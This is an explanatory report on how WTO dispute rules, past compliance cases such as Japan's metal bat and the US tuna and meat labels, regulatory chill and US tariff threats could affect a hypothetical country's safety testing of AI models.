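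The 62 participants include the EU and each of its 27 countries separately, so the arrangement covers 35 trade policies. China, Japan, the UK, Canada and Brazil are among the signatories of Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). The United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia have not joined. According to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, the United States says the arrangement repeats the Appellate Body's overreach, while India argues that a group of willing countries acting together undermines consensus in the WTO.

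The EU and China can therefore get binding rulings against each other. In July 2025, for example, arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. Neither the EU nor China can get a binding ruling against the United States unless it chooses to accept the panel's decision, and either can appeal to block a ruling that the United States wins. A 2021 law partly protects the EU by letting it retaliate, without the WTO's permission, against a government that blocks a ruling with an appeal that no one can hear.

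A therefore has to consider which governments might complain. If A belongs to the MPIA, a British or Chinese complaint could end in a binding decision, but an American complaint could do so only if A accepted the ruling. The United States has the most reason to complain about A's test, because many of the leading developers are American, but a WTO ruling would help it least.

The two sides can still use a panel report as a basis for negotiation. In July 2026, a panel circulated its report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. China and Türkiye, which isn't in the MPIA, have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone a decision on adopting it while they look for a settlement.

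### Japan and the metal bat

Governments have changed their testing systems because of trade complaints, even without a ruling. One of the earliest examples is a dispute about softball bats.

In 1982 the Japanese Rubberized Baseball League would approve a metal bat only if it carried the Japanese government's "S" mark. Japanese manufacturers could register their factories, have them inspected, and then certify their own bats. In early June an American manufacturer applied for the same treatment. The inspection institute refused and said it would inspect each shipment on arrival. The United States complained under the 1979 Standards Code that its producers had worse access to certification than Japanese producers (GATT, *Request for Initiation of Dispute Settlement Procedures Under Article 14.4*, 1982).

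The case never reached a panel, according to the WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)*. But on 18 May 1983, less than a year after the institute's refusal, Japan's parliament amended sixteen laws to let foreign manufacturers apply for approval directly. The amendments covered many products besides bats, including gas appliances, cars, medicines and fertilizer, according to GATT's *Amendments to the Related Laws Concerning Standards and Certification Systems* (1983). Foreign manufacturers of some products, such as medicines and farm chemicals, had to appoint an agent in Japan.

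Two months earlier the Japanese government had also promised to accept foreign test data that it could confirm were reliable, unless it had compelling reasons not to. It said it would move its standards closer to international ones and give foreign governments at least nine weeks, instead of 45 days, to comment on drafts. GATT's *Improvement of Japan's Standards and Certification Systems* (1983) presents these measures as a response to the Standards Code and to requests from trading partners.

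A 1985 Japanese programme added 88 changes to standards, certification and import procedures, including a switch from government certification to self-certification for some products (GATT's *Japan* (1985)). Japan had also required safety studies of farm chemicals to be done in its few government laboratories. That year it began accepting American companies' data and an international standard for how laboratories should work, a change similar to what A's critics want.

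#### Did the complaint cause the reforms?

*Dispute Settlement Pursuant to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (Coccodrilli, 1983) uses the bat case to examine how well the Code's procedures worked. The Code may have been less effective than the sequence of events suggests, because Japan was already under pressure to open its market. On 28 May 1982, days before the institute rejected the American application, Japan announced a package that included better testing procedures (GATT, *Additional Measures to Open Up the Japanese Market*, 1982).

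The US trade deficit with Japan reached $37 billion in 1984. Sakoh (1985), in *U.S.-Japan Trade Tension Part 2*, credits Japan's 1985 reforms largely to "extraordinary pressure" from Washington and says Japan acted on telecommunications equipment because Congress had threatened to retaliate. This account isn't neutral, since Sakoh worked for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that wanted Washington to keep pressing.

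Most likely, Japan wanted to offer something because of the trade deficit, and learned what to offer from complaints under the Code. A ministry can work out which law to amend from a complaint about a refused application to register a bat factory, but not from a general demand to "open the market".

The reforms didn't guarantee sales. Easton, an American company, had sold aluminium bats in Japan since 1987, but told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that it was selling "peanuts" there. Being able to get a certificate doesn't remove other obstacles, such as established brands and distributors' habits. An AI developer that passes A's test may also struggle to sell there if A's ministries and banks already use a domestic model.

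### What governments did after losing six disputes

The table counts the years from the request for consultations.

| Measure | Defect found | Change made | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on the name "sardines" | Contradicted an international standard | Sellers of other species may use "sardines" with the scientific name | 2 |
| US dolphin-safe label for tuna | Checks didn't match the risks in different fisheries | More checks for other fisheries; Mexico's stayed | 7 to the last change, 10 to final approval |
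| US origin labels for meat | Heavy record-keeping gave shoppers little information | More detailed labels, then repeal for beef and pork | 7 |
| EU ban on seal products | Unfair design and use of the exception for indigenous hunts | One exception abolished, the other tightened | 6 |
| Russian certification of railway parts | Partners' certificates refused for Ukrainian parts | No reopening to the Ukrainian factories is apparent | 4 to the ruling |
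| EU limits on palm oil fuel | Late review of crop data and faulty low-risk criteria | Ruling required repairs to both; the limits could stay | 3 to the ruling |

Only the sardine case was a clear win for the exporter. Peru's canners gained the right to put the word "sardines" on the tin, though not the name "Peruvian sardines". The two sides notified a settlement in July 2003.

In the tuna dispute, Mexico hoped to get its tuna labelled dolphin-safe, but the United States responded by tightening its checks on other fisheries. In April 2017 an arbitrator set the retaliation Mexico could impose at $163 million a year, based on the 2013 version of the rules. The 2016 version then survived Mexico's challenge. After ten years, the Mexican fleet's fishing method still didn't qualify for the label.

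The EU did something similar with its ban on seal products. In 2015 it abolished the exception for hunts that manage marine resources and added animal welfare conditions to the one for indigenous hunts. It also approved a body in Nunavut, in northern Canada, to certify products from Inuit hunts there. The written rules became stricter, but the indigenous hunters the exception was meant to help could use it more easily.

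In 2013 the United States tried to fix the imbalance between records and labels by requiring meat labels to say where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered. This gave shoppers more information but made it harder to mix meat from different countries. The Appellate Body ruled against the new version in 2015. That December, an arbitrator allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by roughly $1 billion a year between them. Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork eleven days later. It had kept them through three years of adverse rulings, which suggests that the prospect of tariffs on other American exports mattered more than the legal findings.

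The ruling required Russia to stop discriminating when it decided which certificates to recognize, but it couldn't repair relations with Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended any practical prospect of the trade resuming.

The palm oil rulings required the EU to improve how it ran its system, but not to treat palm oil as harmless. A new review of the data could just as easily add another crop to the high-risk list as remove palm oil from it.

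A losing government can also keep its rule and compensate the complaining government in other ways. After the clove cigarette ruling, the United States kept its ban and did not extend it to menthol. It settled with Indonesia in 2014, partly by making promises on other trade matters.

#### An approval system that stayed slow

Unlike the six cases, a dispute over genetically modified crops involved a government testing each new product before sale, as A does, though it fell mainly under the WTO's separate agreement on food safety. In 2006 a panel found that the EU had delayed its approvals without justification. The EU has since approved many crops and settled with Canada and Argentina, but it still reports to the WTO on its progress in the case the United States brought.

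EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) records votes earlier that month on two modified soybeans and a renewal for one type of maize. The committee of national experts gave "no opinion" on all three, so the decisions went to an appeal committee. The panel could rule against a delay, but it couldn't make the EU's governments agree about a crop. A could face the same problem if its law guaranteed developers a result in 90 days while its officials kept disagreeing about how dangerous a model must be to fail.

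#### How typical these cases are

Six disputes are too few to estimate a compliance rate. GAO's *World Trade Organization* (2000), from the US government's audit office, examined 42 completed cases involving the United States and found that most had led to changes in foreign laws or practices that commercially benefited the United States. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service counted 14 cases in which the United States either hadn't carried out a ruling or had acted without fully resolving the dispute, though it had complied in many others. Both counts predate the Appellate Body's shutdown.

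Robert Wolfe argues in *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (Trade β Blog, 2026) that people notice breaches and overlook ordinary compliance. He cites the WTO's estimate that 72% of goods trade still takes place under its basic rule of treating trading partners equally. That figure concerns tariffs, so A can't use it to predict how other governments will treat their duties on testing. But it's a reason to doubt that governments ignore WTO law as soon as nobody can enforce it.

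### Does fear of litigation stop regulators?

Critics of trade law argue that governments weaken or delay rules because they fear a dispute, an effect known as regulatory chill. This effect is hard to measure because the main evidence would be laws that governments never passed.

The best-known examples come from tobacco. New Zealand introduced a bill for plain cigarette packs in 2014 but didn't pass it until 2016, holding it back while other countries and companies challenged Australia's law. Namibia was slow to carry out a 2010 tobacco law after cigarette companies warned that it violated trade treaties. Sending such a warning costs a company almost nothing, and a small health ministry may have no trade lawyer to explain how weak the argument is.

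But Ireland, the UK and France passed plain packaging laws in 2015 and 2016 without waiting for the WTO to decide Australia's case, which Australia later won. The same threat delayed one government but not these three, so its effect seems to depend on a government's resources and willingness to take risks.

The rulings give regulators little reason to fear for the level of protection they choose. France kept its asbestos ban. The United States could have kept its ban on flavoured cigarettes by extending it to menthol, and could reserve its dolphin-safe label for tuna caught without encircling dolphins. In the seal case, the Appellate Body accepted public moral concern about the hunts as a reason to restrict trade. When governments lost, it was because of an exemption, a badly matched check or an unfair procedure.

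A stronger counterexample is the case the EU lost in 1998 over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. It lost because it had no risk assessment to support the ban. That case also came under the food safety agreement, which requires such an assessment, while the TBT Agreement has no equally strict rule. The EU kept the ban despite losing, faced a decade of American retaliation worth up to $117 million a year, and then settled by letting in more hormone-free beef.

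This record may be too reassuring. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and unequal treatment is easier to prove than excessive caution. If a government challenged A's test directly, a panel would have to judge a product whose risks are much less certain than those of asbestos.

For AI, fear of a dispute is more likely to affect how officials write a rule than whether they write one. The best evidence so far is the internal papers on the EU's source-code rule, which show trade officials narrowing access before the draft became public. Whether that's harmful depends on what officials cut. The public loses nothing if A drops its demand for a second copy of the weights, but if A gives up testing models with their refusals removed, it could miss the capability it was most worried about.

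### Tariff threats outside the WTO

Section 301 lets American firms ask for a WTO case, and it also lets the US government investigate foreign practices and impose duties itself. Brazil's complaint is about two such sets of duties: an extra 25% on all Brazilian products, with some exemptions, and a further 12.5% over allegations of forced labour. The investigation behind the 25% duty began in July 2025, and its subjects included Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments.

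Brazil says the duties violate both GATT and the WTO's dispute rules, which forbid Members to retaliate based on their own finding that another Member has broken WTO law. The United States says it is addressing longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies. Even if Brazil wins before a panel, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and keep the duties in force for as long as it likes.

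The US government usually names its targets well in advance. The US Trade Representative's annual *National Trade Estimate Report* lists foreign trade barriers by country, including digital rules. American technology associations have complained about the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI law in the consultation on the report. A listing has no legal effect, but a foreign ministry can learn from it what American negotiators may ask for next.

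In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. That August he threatened to impose further tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The chip restrictions would be especially serious for A, whose laboratory needs advanced chips to run the models it tests.

Some governments have given way to American pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In November 2025 South Korea promised that its laws on digital services wouldn't discriminate against American companies. Neither concession involved a safety test, and governments can trade away a tax much more easily than a rule meant to prevent an epidemic.

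The pressure on AI rules has had less clear results. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the European Commission not to adopt its code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission published the code in July. The EU later delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which American officials and companies had criticized. It blamed late standards and unprepared national authorities, and European companies had also asked for a delay. As with Japan's reforms in 1983, several pressures pushed in the same direction, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

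A threatened tariff can also far exceed the harm a test causes. If A's wait costs American developers $9 million on each of ten models a year, they lose $90 million a year, and a WTO arbitrator would set American retaliation at about that amount. A 25% duty on $10 billion of A's exports would come to $2.5 billion, nearly 28 times as much. Correcting the defects in its rule would protect A well against a WTO complaint, but much less against a government that objects to the testing itself and doesn't need a panel's permission to act.
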